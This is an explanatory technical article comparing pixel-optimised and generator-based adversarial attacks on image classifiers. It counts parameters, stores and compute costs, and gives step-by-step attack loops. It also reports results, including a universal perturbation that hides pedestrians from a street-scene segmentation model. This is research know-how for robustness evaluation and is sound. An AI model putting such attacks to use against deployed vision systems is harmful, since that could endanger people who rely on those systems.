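# Parameter efficiency of adversarial attacks: optimising pixels directly versus training a perturbation generator

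## What are the two ways of making an adversarial perturbation?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that causes a machine-learning model to make a mistake. Most research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a photograph one label from a fixed list. The change is usually too faint for a person to notice. Szegedy and colleagues described such perturbations in 2013, and researchers now use them to evaluate robustness, meaning how well a classifier keeps its accuracy under attack.

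An evaluation of this kind is only as good as its search for the perturbation, which is commonly done in two ways. A pixel-optimised attack adjusts the values of the perturbation itself, step by step, so it adjusts as many numbers as the image contains. A generator-based attack trains a separate neural network, the generator, to output the perturbation, and this network usually has millions of weights. Parameter efficiency concerns how much those additional numbers improve the attack.

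### The attack problem

A colour image is a list of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255. Let x be the image, y its correct label, f the classifier and δ the perturbation, a list of the same length as x. The loss L measures how badly the classifier's output fits a label. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to that label. Developers train a classifier by changing its weights so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image so that the loss rises:

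maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats this as the inner half of a larger problem, in which the defender chooses the classifier's weights to keep the attacker's maximum low. Here ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value, and ε is the perturbation budget. With a budget of 10, every value in the image may move by up to 10 in either direction. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses a budget of 10, following earlier work, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) allows 16. Papers that rescale pixel values to the range 0 to 1 write these budgets as 10/255 and 16/255.

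Some attacks look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, with no budget fixed in advance. *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021) describes these attacks as slower and more cumbersome. One of them, DeepFool, repeatedly moves the image towards the nearest decision boundary, the surface in image space where the classifier's predicted label changes.

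The formula above describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds if the model predicts any wrong label. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t and minimises L(f(x + δ), t) within the same budget.

Both methods require gradients, so the attacker needs a model whose weights they can access, called the surrogate. If the surrogate is also the target, the attack is called white-box. Otherwise, the attacker makes the perturbation using the surrogate and tries it on a model that wasn't used to make it. If the attack succeeds on that model, the perturbation is said to transfer.

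### Adjusting the pixels

The standard pixel-optimised attack is projected gradient descent. The name comes from optimisation theory, although here the method climbs the loss instead of descending it. For one image it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random δ inside the budget.
2. Add δ to the image, run the classifier and compute the loss.
3. Work backwards through the classifier to obtain the gradient: for each value in δ, how fast the loss rises as that value increases.
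4. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
5. Project: set any value beyond ε or −ε back to that limit. Implementations also keep x + δ between 0 and 255.
6. Return to step 2, for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇L)), where ∇L is the gradient with respect to δ and Π is the projection. In their benchmark, Wang and colleagues take ten steps of 1.6 for untargeted attacks and 300 steps for targeted ones. With their budget of 16, a pixel value of 120 can end anywhere from 104 to 136. Starting from 120, the pixel reaches either limit in ten steps only if every step is in the same direction.

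Earlier versions were simpler. The fast gradient sign method uses the whole perturbation budget in a single step, and its iterative form takes several small steps, starting from zero perturbation. Zhang and colleagues point out that projected gradient descent differs from this iterative form in its random start, which also lets the attacker try again from a different point. Mądry and colleagues restarted the method from 100,000 random points around single images, both handwritten digits and small photographs, and the final losses clustered tightly without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher losses. The method has changed little since, and *Learning with Bilevel-Minimax Optimization for Efficient and Reliable Transfer Attacks* (2026) still takes it as the baseline to improve on.

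A per-image attack produces a perturbation for one image, and the attacker starts again for the next. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), which appeared at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2017, showed that a single fixed perturbation can change the predicted label of most images. This perturbation, δ, must stay within the budget and change the label on at least a chosen share of images. The algorithm for finding it visits a set of images one at a time, skipping any whose label the current δ already changes. For each of the others, DeepFool computes the smallest extra perturbation that would change the label, and the algorithm adds this to δ and projects the sum back into the budget. It makes further passes through the set until δ changes the label on the required share of images.

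Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, brought the universal case much closer to the single-image loop. They maximise the average loss over N images:

maximise (1/N) Σ L(f(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Each step takes a minibatch (a small group of images), averages the gradient with respect to the shared δ, then updates δ and projects it. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a perturbation could in principle raise the average loss by producing an enormous loss on one image while leaving the others correctly classified. Shafahi and colleagues therefore cap the loss that any single image can contribute.

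### Training a generator

Baluja and Fischer took the idea for *Adversarial Transformation Networks* (2017) from artistic style transfer. Early style-transfer programs repainted a photograph by gradient descent on its pixels, and later ones replaced this with a trained network that needed only one pass. Baluja and Fischer made the same substitution for adversarial examples in March 2017. In August, *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (Hayes and Danezis, 2017) applied generators to universal perturbations. Two more generator methods, *NAG* (2017) and *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, 2017), came out later that year and appeared at CVPR in 2018.

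Poursaeed and colleagues' training loop is a clear example of the type. Call the generator G and its weights θ.

1. Feed G an input. For a universal perturbation this is a random pattern, drawn once and then fixed. For per-image perturbations it is the image x.
2. Take the output, which has the shape of an image, and multiply it by min(1, ε/‖G‖), where ‖G‖ is the size of the output. An output over the budget shrinks to fit and a smaller one stays as it is.
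3. Add the result to an image and clip the sum to the valid range of pixel values.
4. Run the target model on the perturbed image and compute a loss that falls as the model errs.
5. Work backwards through the target model and on into the generator, and update θ.
6. Repeat with more images.

*Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) emphasises that the target model's weights stay frozen while the generator trains. Gradients still pass through the target model to the generator. Once training ends, the attacker can discard the target model, because a single pass through the generator yields a perturbation.

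Step 2 scales the whole perturbation, whereas the pixel loop projects it. Suppose the budget is 10 and the raw output contains one value of 40 and another of 8. Projection reduces the 40 to 10 and leaves the 8 alone. Scaling multiplies every value by a quarter, so the 40 becomes 10 and the 8 becomes 2. A single extreme value can therefore leave much of the budget unused elsewhere in the perturbation. Scaling can also be used when optimising pixels directly, as Weng and colleagues do.

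Other generators vary the scheme. Hayes and Danezis feed theirs a vector of 100 random numbers, and each new vector gives a different universal perturbation. They start with a small scaling factor, such as a tenth of the maximum, and raise it whenever the training loss stops falling. *NAG* adapts the generative adversarial network, in which a generator trains against a second network, the discriminator, that is also learning. It replaces the discriminator with the frozen target model and adds a loss term that keeps the perturbations from all becoming the same. Baluja and Fischer minimise a weighted sum of the distance from the original image and the error in the classifier's output, instead of setting a hard budget. Poursaeed and colleagues object that this puts no fixed bound on the perturbation.

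### Which variables the attacker adjusts

The literature has several names for this division, and some are misleading. Wang and colleagues sort transfer attacks into six classes, including "gradient-based" and "generation-based", but generation-based attacks also use gradients. One of them, GE-AdvGAN, works by editing the gradients that update the generator. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) uses "optimisation-based" and "generation-based", although training a generator is also optimisation. The terms "noise-based" and "generator-based" are more accurate. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Sun, Sun and Zhao, 2025) adopts them from Weng and colleagues.

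In both methods, the perturbation is a function δ(θ) of the numbers θ that the optimiser adjusts to maximise the loss. In a pixel-optimised attack δ(θ) is θ itself, and in a generator-based attack it is the scaled output of a network with weights θ. Both attacks compute the gradient with respect to δ by backpropagating through the frozen classifier. A pixel-optimised attack uses that gradient directly, while a generator-based attack applies the chain rule, multiplying it by the rate at which δ changes with θ to get the gradient for the generator's weights.

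Pixels and generator weights are two of several things an attack can optimise. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that searches the latent space of a pretrained generative model, meaning the internal codes from which the model builds images. The pixel and generator approaches can also overlap. Zhang and colleagues treat a universal perturbation as if it were a set of network weights and train it with Adam, a standard optimiser for neural networks.

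Either kind of attack can produce per-image or universal perturbations, which gives four cases. Published comparisons do not always separate them. Weng and colleagues class a generator that takes the image as input as a universal attack, because one trained generator serves every image. Their experiments therefore compare a single fixed perturbation with a generator that can tailor its output to each image, an advantage separate from the number of weights. It is safer to use "universal" to describe only the perturbation, not the generator.

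A generator designed to tailor its perturbation to each image may not do so. Baluja and Fischer trained two architectures to output a perturbation for each input image, but both learned to produce nearly the same pattern regardless of the image.

### Measuring success

The two most common measures are the fooling rate and the attack success rate. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds the perturbation, so it compares f(x + δ) with f(x). For an untargeted attack, the attack success rate is the share of perturbed images that the model misclassifies, so it compares f(x + δ) with the true label y.

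The fooling rate and the attack success rate can differ when the model already makes mistakes. The VGG-19 classifier that Hayes and Danezis attacked labels about 71% of their ImageNet photographs correctly. An all-zero perturbation would have a fooling rate of 0% on it, but an attack success rate of about 29%. The two measures are equal if the evaluator keeps only images that the model originally classified correctly.

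A targeted attack succeeds when the model outputs the chosen label. Sun et al. and Weng et al. exclude images that already belong to the target class, since those would count as successes without any perturbation.

Fooling rates can also be misleading in studies of transfer. Gu and colleagues define the fooling rate as the share of examples that fool the unseen model among those that fooled the surrogate. If 800 of 1,000 perturbed images fool the surrogate, and 400 of these and no others fool the unseen model, their definition gives 50%, although only 40% of all the images fool the unseen model.

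### Three counts called "parameters"

"Number of parameters" can mean three things for an attack. Trained parameters are the numbers that the attacker's optimiser adjusts. Stored parameters are the numbers that the attacker must keep to use the attack later. The output size is the number of values in the perturbation. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for ImageNet classifiers, the output size is 3 × 224 × 224 = 150,528 in all four cases, but the numbers of trained and stored parameters vary.

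| Case | Trained parameters | Stored parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel-optimised, per-image | 150,528, afresh for every image | 150,528 for every image attacked |
| Pixel-optimised, universal | 150,528, once | 150,528 |
| Generator-based, per-image | all the generator's weights | all the generator's weights |
| Generator-based, universal | all the generator's weights | 150,528 if one perturbation is enough |

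Generators for images of this size are large. Baluja and Fischer's, built for slightly bigger images, had between 3.4 million and 233.7 million weights. But optimising pixels separately for each image can also take a lot of storage. The perturbations for 1,000 images contain about 150.5 million numbers, and the attacker needs the surrogate model again for each further image.

The three counts differ most for a universal generator with a fixed input. The attacker trains millions of weights, runs the generator once, saves the 150,528 output values and deletes the weights. The saved values are a universal perturbation, the same size as one made by adjusting pixels directly. An attacker who wants many different perturbations has a reason to keep the weights, because a generator like that of Hayes and Danezis needs only a new vector of 100 random numbers to make each further one.

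## How many numbers does each method train and store?

A universal perturbation for 224 by 224 pixel images has 150,528 values. Published generators for images of about that size have tens to about a thousand times as many weights. Few papers state the total number of weights, but readers can calculate it when the paper or its code lists the layers.

### The pixel side

The number of values trained for a universal perturbation does not depend on the number of training images. An attacker adjusts the same 150,528 values with 100 images as with 10,000. The attacker sets the budget, the step size and the number of steps by hand rather than training them.

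A per-image attack optimises a new perturbation for every image, so by the 53rd image the attacker has adjusted more numbers in total than the most common residual generator contains. The attacker doesn't have to store all of these numbers, because they can delete each perturbation after using it.

### The residual generator

Most image generators consist of convolutional layers. Such a layer treats its data as a stack of grids, called channels, and slides small filters (kernels) across them, using the same weights at every position. Its weight count is therefore

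kernel height × kernel width × input channels × output channels

and the size of the image does not enter into it.

*generators.py*, a code file that credits Muzammal Naseer's repository on cross-domain perturbations, contains the common design in full. The network turns the image's three colour channels into 64, then halves the height and width twice, doubling the channels each time, to 128 and then 256. Six residual blocks follow, each of which applies two convolutions and adds the result to the block's input. Two upsampling layers restore the original height and width, and a final layer reduces the channels to three.

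| Layer | Kernel | Channels in and out | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 7 × 7 | 3 to 64 | 9,408 |
| First downsampling | 3 × 3 | 64 to 128 | 73,728 |
| Second downsampling | 3 × 3 | 128 to 256 | 294,912 |
| Six residual blocks (12 convolutions) | 3 × 3 | 256 to 256 | 7,077,888 |
| First upsampling | 3 × 3 | 256 to 128 | 294,912 |
| Second upsampling | 3 × 3 | 128 to 64 | 73,728 |
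| Last convolution | 7 × 7 | 64 to 3 | 9,408 |
| Total | | | 7,833,984 |

The total is 52 times the size of a universal perturbation, and the residual blocks account for 90% of it. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel, adds 7,424 trained numbers, and the last layer has three biases (constants added to its output), so the optimiser adjusts 7,841,411 numbers in all. The stored count is slightly higher because batch normalisation also keeps a running mean and variance for each channel, another 7,424 numbers that the network uses later but gradient descent does not adjust.

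The gap is wider when measured in bytes. With a budget of 10, each value in a perturbation can be rounded to one of 21 whole numbers and stored in one byte, so the perturbation takes about 0.15 megabytes. Generator weights usually take four bytes each, so the six-block generator needs about 31 megabytes, roughly 208 times as much.

A larger version has nine residual blocks and takes its architecture from CycleGAN, a network that translates images from one style to another. The code walkthrough *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation Using CycleGAN* quotes the original paper's rule of six blocks for 128 by 128 images and nine for 256 by 256 or larger. Each block has 1,179,648 weights, so the three extra blocks bring the total to 11,372,928. Attackers who use six blocks at 224 by 224 are therefore using CycleGAN's smaller network on images close to the 256 by 256 size at which the rule calls for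 nine.

The figure of 64 starting channels is a convention, and not every attack follows it. The appendix to Poursaeed and colleagues' paper lists 50 channels in the first layer for untargeted per-image attacks and 57 for targeted ones, both with six blocks. For a network with the layout above, w starting channels and B residual blocks, the number of convolution weights is

294w + (180 + 288B)w²

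If their generators follow this layout, the 50-channel version has about 4.8 million weights and the 57-channel version about 6.2 million. For semantic segmentation of 1,024 by 512 pixel street scenes, in which the model labels every pixel, they used nine blocks and 145 channels, which gives about 58.3 million weights. They explain that this task needed a network with more capacity.

Because w is squared, halving the number of channels cuts the number of weights to about a quarter. A six-block generator with 32 starting channels has about 1.96 million weights. With eight starting channels it has 124,464, which is fewer than the number of values in the perturbation it outputs. A generator-based attack can therefore have fewer trained parameters than a pixel-optimised one, although the formula does not measure how well such a narrow network would attack.

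### U-Nets

Poursaeed and colleagues also tried a U-Net, which shrinks the image through a series of layers and then enlarges it. Skip connections copy the output of each shrinking layer to the enlarging layer of the same resolution. The copying adds no weights directly, but it doubles the number of input channels, and therefore the number of weights, in most of the enlarging layers.

They used the U-Net for universal perturbations under a limit on total (Euclidean) size, and the residual generator for those under a limit on the change to each value. The residual generator did better in most of their experiments. Their appendix describes the U-Net for street scenes as having eight layers, with 200 filters in the first, but omits the kernel sizes and the later widths, so its parameter count is unknown.

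As a guide to scale, the standard U-Net from pix2pix, the image-translation system by Isola and colleagues that Poursaeed and colleagues cite as a model, has about 54.4 million convolution weights. It uses 4 × 4 kernels, widens from 64 channels to 512, and has eight shrinking layers and eight enlarging ones. Each shrinking layer halves the image's width and height, so the network takes 256 × 256 images rather than 224 × 224, since 224 can be halved only five times before the result is odd. It has seven times as many weights as the six-block residual generator, mainly because many of its layers have 512 channels, while the residual generator has at most 256.

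### Generators that start from noise

The Universal Adversarial Network of Hayes and Danezis passes its 100 random numbers through five deconvolution layers, which enlarge them into a 33 by 33 colour grid. Three fully connected layers follow, each with a separate weight for every pair of input and output.

Those three layers contain nearly all the weights:

- From the 3,267 values in the grid to 512 units: 1,672,704 weights.
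- From 512 units to 1,024: 524,288 weights.
- From 1,024 units to the 150,528 output values: 154,140,672 weights.

Together they have about 156.3 million weights. The paper omits the kernel sizes of the deconvolution layers, but the listed output sizes fit 3 × 3 kernels, which would add about 0.6 million weights.

The last layer alone has 1,024 times as many weights as the perturbation has numbers. Fully connected layers also usually have one bias per output, which would add another 150,528 numbers here. If training set every weight in the last layer to zero, those biases would be a universal perturbation. The network therefore includes the pixel-optimised attack as a special case, but has more than 150 million additional numbers.

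*NAG* passes ten random numbers through a fully connected layer and then five deconvolution layers. The paper omits the widths of these layers, and the readme for its official code mentions only that the generator is a modified version of an existing one. In an unofficial reimplementation, *NAG Pytorch*, the widths fall from 1,024 channels to 64 before the three-channel output. All kernels are 4 × 4, giving a total of 11,308,032 convolution weights, nearly three-quarters of them in the layer from 1,024 channels to 512.

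This count is only a rough guide to the original. The reimplementation also removes negative values just before the final step, a fault absent from the original description, so it can brighten pixels but never darken them. This fault doesn't change the number of weights, but it makes the code a poor basis for judging the attack's strength.

The length of the random input has little effect on the total. In the reimplementation, using 100 random numbers instead of 10 would add about 1.5 million weights, or 13%. *NAG* reports very similar fooling rates for lengths of 10, 50 and 100, and uses 10 because the perturbations looked more varied.

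### What the papers report

The next table brings the generator counts together. Its last column divides the number of weights by the number of values in the perturbation.

| Generator | Source of the layer sizes | Weights | Weights per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, six blocks | *generators.py* | 7.8 million | 52 |
| *NAG* | *NAG Pytorch*, unofficial | 11.3 million | 75 |
| Residual, nine blocks | CycleGAN's plan | 11.4 million | 76 |
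| U-Net, eight layers | pix2pix's plan, at 256 by 256 | 54.4 million | 277 |
| Universal Adversarial Network | Hayes and Danezis, assuming 3 × 3 kernels | 157.0 million | 1,043 |

The papers that introduced the attacks don't report these totals. Hayes and Danezis list their layers without adding up the weights, and Poursaeed and colleagues report only the number of blocks or layers and the width of the first layer. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2020) describes a generator with three convolutions, two residual blocks and two decoders, but doesn't give the layer widths. One decoder outputs an ordinary perturbation, and the other outputs a flow field, which uses two numbers per pixel to shift the image's contents slightly. For a 224 by 224 image, an attacker who saves both must store 250,880 numbers, compared with 150,528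 for the perturbation alone.

Baluja and Fischer are an exception, having given parameter totals for their generators in 2017. *generators.py* also prints its total, in millions, when run as a script.

The weights of one generator can also understate the size of an attack. *NAT* (2025) trains a separate generator for each of the 512 neurons (channels) in one layer of the surrogate, a VGG-16 classifier. It trains all 512 briefly on about 3% of the ImageNet training images, then trains the 40 that transfer best on the full set. If each were the six-block generator above, the 40 would contain about 313 million weights and all 512 about 4 billion. Targeted attacks can need even more generators. *Everywhere Attack* (2025) calculates that TTP, an earlier method, would need 4,000 to cover 1,000 labels and four surrogates. *Once a MAN* (Han, 2019), however, trains a single generator for all the labels.

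### A learned update rule with 120 parameters

*Improved Adversarial Training via Learned Optimizer* (Xiong and Hsieh, 2020) directly compares parameter counts. The paper is about adversarial training, a defence that trains a classifier on perturbed images. Each training step needs new perturbations, which projected gradient descent usually generates.

They first show that the fixed step size in projected gradient descent weakens the attack. On handwritten digits, an adversarially trained classifier kept 87.33% accuracy under the ordinary attack, but 86.09% when the attack searched for a good step size each time. The search needs many extra loss calculations, so they trained a small recurrent network, which carries memory from step to step, to choose the steps.

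The network handles each pixel value separately. For each value it keeps a memory h of ten numbers, which starts at zero, and at every step it receives the gradient g for that value:

step = tanh(V·h)

new h = tanh(U·g + W·h)

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. W has 100 weights and determines how the old memory carries over. U has ten weights and adds the new gradient to the memory. V has ten weights and converts the memory into a step up or down. The three have 120 weights in total. The attack adds the step to the pixel value, projects the result back into the budget and computes a new gradient.

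Xiong and Hsieh left biases out of the network because a bias would keep changing the pixels near the best perturbation, where the gradient is close to zero and the pixels should stop changing. Training alternates between updating the network and updating the classifier. The network learns to raise the classifier's loss over ten steps, with later steps weighted more heavily.

The network uses the same 120 weights for every pixel value of every image. The experiments used CIFAR-10, whose 32 by 32 photographs have 3,072 values each, so each perturbation has about 26 times as many values as the network has weights. The network needs more working memory, ten numbers per value or 30,720 per image, but the attacker can discard these when the attack on that image ends.

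Xiong and Hsieh compare their network with L2LDA, a convolutional generator that Jang and colleagues had published in 2019 for the same purpose:

| Method | Parameters | Seconds per training epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent optimiser, standard adversarial training | 120 | 268.5 |
| Recurrent optimiser, TRADES | 120 | 443.5 |
| L2LDA generator | 500,944 | 1,972.4 |

TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against accuracy on perturbed ones. The generator has about 4,170 times as many parameters as the recurrent optimiser, which the paper rounds up to "almost 5000".

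The times are weaker evidence about parameter counts because they cover a full pass through the training data, including training the classifier. Switching to TRADES raises the time by 65%, although the optimiser still has 120 parameters. Projected gradient descent has no trained weights, and adversarial training with it takes about half as long as with the recurrent optimiser.

Xiong and Hsieh also used the trained recurrent optimiser as an attack. Against an adversarially trained VGG-16 classifier on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8, ten steps of projected gradient descent left 42.3% accuracy and ten steps of the L2LDA generator left 43.6%. Ten steps of the recurrent optimiser left 41.1%, close to the 40.8% that projected gradient descent reached in 100 steps. The L2LDA generator, with half a million parameters, was therefore the weakest of the three. However, both learned attacks were trained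 with other classifiers, not this one.

The recurrent optimiser was not always the strongest attack. Against a VGG-16 trained with TRADES, it reduced accuracy to 48.4%, while 100 steps of an older pixel-optimised attack by Carlini and Wagner reduced it to 45.9%.

This design combines features of both classes. Like a generator-based attack, it trains a network once and reuses it on new images. But the network takes a gradient as input, rather than an image or random noise, and outputs one step rather than a finished perturbation. For each new image, the attacker still adjusts every pixel value over several rounds, as in a pixel-optimised attack.

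Unlike a trained generator, the recurrent optimiser needs a model to supply gradients for every new image. An attacker who plans to reuse it must therefore store both its 120 weights and a surrogate model, which usually has millions.

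## How do the counts grow with image size and number of targets?

The number of values in a perturbation grows with the area of the image, while a convolutional generator keeps the same number of weights, so on a large enough image the perturbation has more parameters. Targeting many different labels also favours the generator, since one generator can produce perturbations for all of them.

### Image size

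A perturbation for a square colour image N pixels wide has 3N² values, so doubling the width quadruples the count. The six-block residual generator has 7,833,984 convolution weights whatever the image size. The two counts are equal at a width of about 1,616 pixels.

| Image width | Values in one perturbation | Generator weights per value | Multiplications in one generator pass |
|---|---|---|---|
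| 32 | 3,072 | 2,550 | 0.55 billion |
| 224 | 150,528 | 52 | 26.8 billion |
| 512 | 786,432 | 10 | 140 billion |
| 1,024 | 3,145,728 | 2.5 | 561 billion |
| 2,048 | 12,582,912 | 0.62 | 2,244 billion |

The last column grows with the area of the image because each layer applies its weights at every position. The first and last convolutions work at full resolution, while the residual blocks work at a quarter of the width and height and so cover a sixteenth as many positions. Together, the layers perform 534,912N² multiplications.

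Memory grows in the same way. Training a generator requires storing each layer's output until the gradient has passed back through that layer, and the convolution outputs alone contain 403N² numbers. At 2,048 pixels, that is about 1.7 billion numbers per image, or 6.8 gigabytes at four bytes each. At this size, the generator has fewer weights than the perturbation has values, but it needs 84 times as much arithmetic as at 224 pixels.

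The crossover also depends on the generator and the unit of storage. The nine-block generator reaches it at about 1,947 pixels. In bytes, the six-block generator is the smaller file only above about 3,235 pixels, because a weight takes four times the space of a rounded perturbation value. An attacker who stores a universal generator instead of its output must also store its random input pattern, which is as large as the image, unless the pattern can be recreated from a random seed.

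Researchers sometimes use a wider generator for larger images. The 50-channel generator that Poursaeed and colleagues used at 224 by 224 has about 32 weights for each value in the perturbation. Their wider network for 1,024 by 512 street scenes has about 37 weights for each of 1,572,864 values, if it follows the standard layout, so the ratio rose slightly instead of falling.

The reported timings are a poor guide to scaling. On the same type of graphics card, the residual generator took 0.28 milliseconds per image for an ImageNet classifier and 335.73 milliseconds per street scene, about 1,200 times as long. The larger images and wider layers would explain at most about a 95-fold increase.

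Generators that start from a vector of random numbers scale less well, because their layers determine the size of the output. The last layer of Hayes and Danezis's network has 1,024 weights for every output value, so it would have about 3.2 billion weights at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At any image size, the network has more weights than the perturbation has values. *NAG* grows much more slowly because it uses deconvolution layers after its first fully connected layer. To double the width, a designer can either start from a larger grid, which quadruples the fully connected layer, or add another deconvolution layer. An extra layer with 64 channels in and out and 4 × 4 kernels has only 65,536 weights, but the attacker has to train the new network.

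### Using a small perturbation on a large image

Many classifiers shrink every photograph to a fixed size, often 224 by 224 pixels, before processing it. An attacker who can add the perturbation after this step needs 150,528 values at that size, whatever the camera's resolution. An attacker who has to alter the original photograph can enlarge a small perturbation to fit, although the resizing may weaken it.

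Even when a model takes large images, the attacker can optimise a small tile and repeat it. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) did this in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation* for Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs that they shrank to 1,024 by 512 pixels. They were concerned that a perturbation with so many values would fit its training images too closely and fail on new ones. Their method averages the gradient over the training images and all the copies of the tile. A 512 by 512 tile has 786,432 values, half as many as the full perturbation.

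One of their attacks is designed to hide pedestrians from the segmentation model while leaving the rest of its output unchanged. On the training images, it hid nearly every pedestrian pixel at every tile size. On new images, smaller tiles, which have fewer parameters, generally hid more pedestrian pixels but preserved less of the background. With 1,700 training images, 512 by 512 tiles and a budget of 10, the attack hid 92% of pedestrian pixels and preserved 86% of the background.

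Another attack by Metzen and colleagues makes the model output the same street layout for every photograph. They optimised all 1,572,864 values without tiling, using 2,975 training images and a budget of 10. The model assigned the attacker's chosen label to 92.7% of pixels in the training images and 91.0% in new ones. Overfitting was therefore small even with the full number of parameters, and they attribute this to the many training images and the unchanging target.

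Poursaeed and colleagues repeated this second attack with a generator, using the same target layout and segmentation model. The generator reached 92.1% on new images at a budget of 10, about one point more than the pixel-optimised perturbation. At a budget of 5 it reached 79.5%, compared with 80.3% for the pixel-optimised perturbation. The generator's additional weights made little difference on these large images. However, they trained and tested it at the same size, so the experiment doesn't show how a generator performs at a resolution it wasn't trained on.

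Attacks on image-quality metrics, which are networks that score how good a picture looks, test the effect of changing size more clearly. Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2022), in *Universal Perturbation Attack on Differentiable No-Reference Image- and Video-Quality Metrics*, trained universal perturbations to raise the scores of seven such metrics without improving the picture. They trained each perturbation at 256 by 256 pixels on 10,000 photographs, then repeated it to cover 1,920 by 1,080 video frames. Each frame has 6,220,800 values, about 32 times the 196,608 they trained.

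Shumitskaya and colleagues added the tiled perturbations to 20 videos, compressed the results at four bitrates and compared each metric's gain with the loss of picture quality. Four of the seven metrics scored between −5.3 and −3.8 on their stability scale, where negative scores mean a metric is vulnerable. The researchers call the other three stable, although two of them scored slightly below zero, at −0.3 and −0.1. A small perturbation can therefore work on much larger images, at least against some quality metrics. The study doesn't measure how much tiling weakens the attack, because it has no perturbation trained at full size for comparison.

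A fully convolutional generator can also run on a larger image without any change to its weights. In the six-block design, however, each output value depends on a patch of the input only about 120 pixels wide, which is about half the width of a 224-pixel image but less than an eighth of the width of a 1,024-pixel one. If the larger image shows the same scene at a higher resolution, each object covers more pixels, so each output value depends on a smaller part of the object. A generator trained on small images may therefore produce weaker attacks on large ones.

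### Larger inputs and vulnerability

A larger image also gives the attacker more values to change, so the total perturbation to the classifier's input can be larger even though the limit on each value stays the same. If each of d values can change by up to ε, the Euclidean size of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared values) can reach ε√d. With ε = 10, the maximum is 554 for a 32×32 colour image, 3,880 at 224×224 and 17,736 at 1,024×1,024.

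Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, worked out how this affects the loss. Their argument is first-order, meaning that it treats the loss as a straight line near the original image. Let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the i-th value. A small perturbation then raises the loss by about Σ gᵢδᵢ. The best choice within the budget moves every value by ε in the direction of its gradient, so the increase is

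ε Σ |gᵢ| = ε × d × (average size of gᵢ)

Developers usually initialise a network's weights with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, which keeps signals from growing as they pass through the layers. The typical gradient then shrinks as 1/√d, so the damage grows as ε√d. This is slower than the growth in proportion to d that Goodfellow and colleagues predicted from a simple linear model, which assumes that the average gradient stays the same. Going from 32 to 224 pixels per side multiplies d by 49, so the predicted damage under ε√d is seven times as large. Random noise does not become more damaging in this way, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel.

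Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved this result for a wide class of untrained fully connected and convolutional networks. To test it after training, they enlarged the 32 by 32 photographs of CIFAR-10 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels a side by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained classifiers with the same number of weights at each size. Accuracy on clean images did not depend on size, but the summed gradient Σ|gᵢ| still grew as √d and the classifiers became more vulnerable as the images grew.

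The result has several limits:

- The proof does not cover trained networks or networks with residual connections, and average pooling, which replaces groups of neighbouring values with their mean, weakens the effect.
- Adversarial training reduced the dependence on size and eventually removed it. Clean accuracy began to suffer at about the strength of training where the dependence nearly disappeared.
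- The attacks in the size experiment changed each value by at most 0.08% of the pixel range, or about 0.2 on the 0 to 255 scale. Universal attacks commonly use a budget of 10, about 50 times as much, and the straight-line approximation is less reliable over such a distance.

The effect doesn't favour either method, because d is the same for pixel-optimised and generator-based attacks on the same classifier. An attacker also doesn't need d free parameters to benefit from it. A repeated tile has far fewer, but it can still change every value in the image by the full budget. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) separates d from the number of free parameters by keeping the image at 224 by 224 and confining the perturbation to a smaller subspace.

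### Many target labels

Targeted universal perturbations for K labels require one perturbation per label, or 150,528 × K values at 224 by 224. If the attacker trains a separate six-block generator for each label, each one has 7.84 million parameters. A conditional generator takes the label as an additional input and uses one set of weights for all K labels.

If adding the label required no extra parameters, a conditional generator would have fewer parameters than separate perturbations once there were more than 52 labels. The number of labels needed falls as images get larger, to ten at 512 pixels and three at 1,024. At 32 pixels it is about 2,550. CIFAR-10 has only ten labels, and separate perturbations for all of them would contain 30,720 values in total, far fewer than the number of weights in the generator.

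A per-image pixel-optimised attack doesn't need additional parameters for each label. The attacker changes the label in the loss and runs the attack again.

Han counted parameters for the 1,000 labels of ImageNet. The next table adds separate universal perturbations to that comparison.

| Method | How many to train | Parameters in total |
|---|---|---|
| One universal perturbation per label | 1,000 | 150.5 million |
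| One generator per label | 1,000 | 7,840 million |
| Conditional generator, label added as channels | 1 | 10.74 million |
| Conditional generator, label rescales channels | 1 | 8.55 million |

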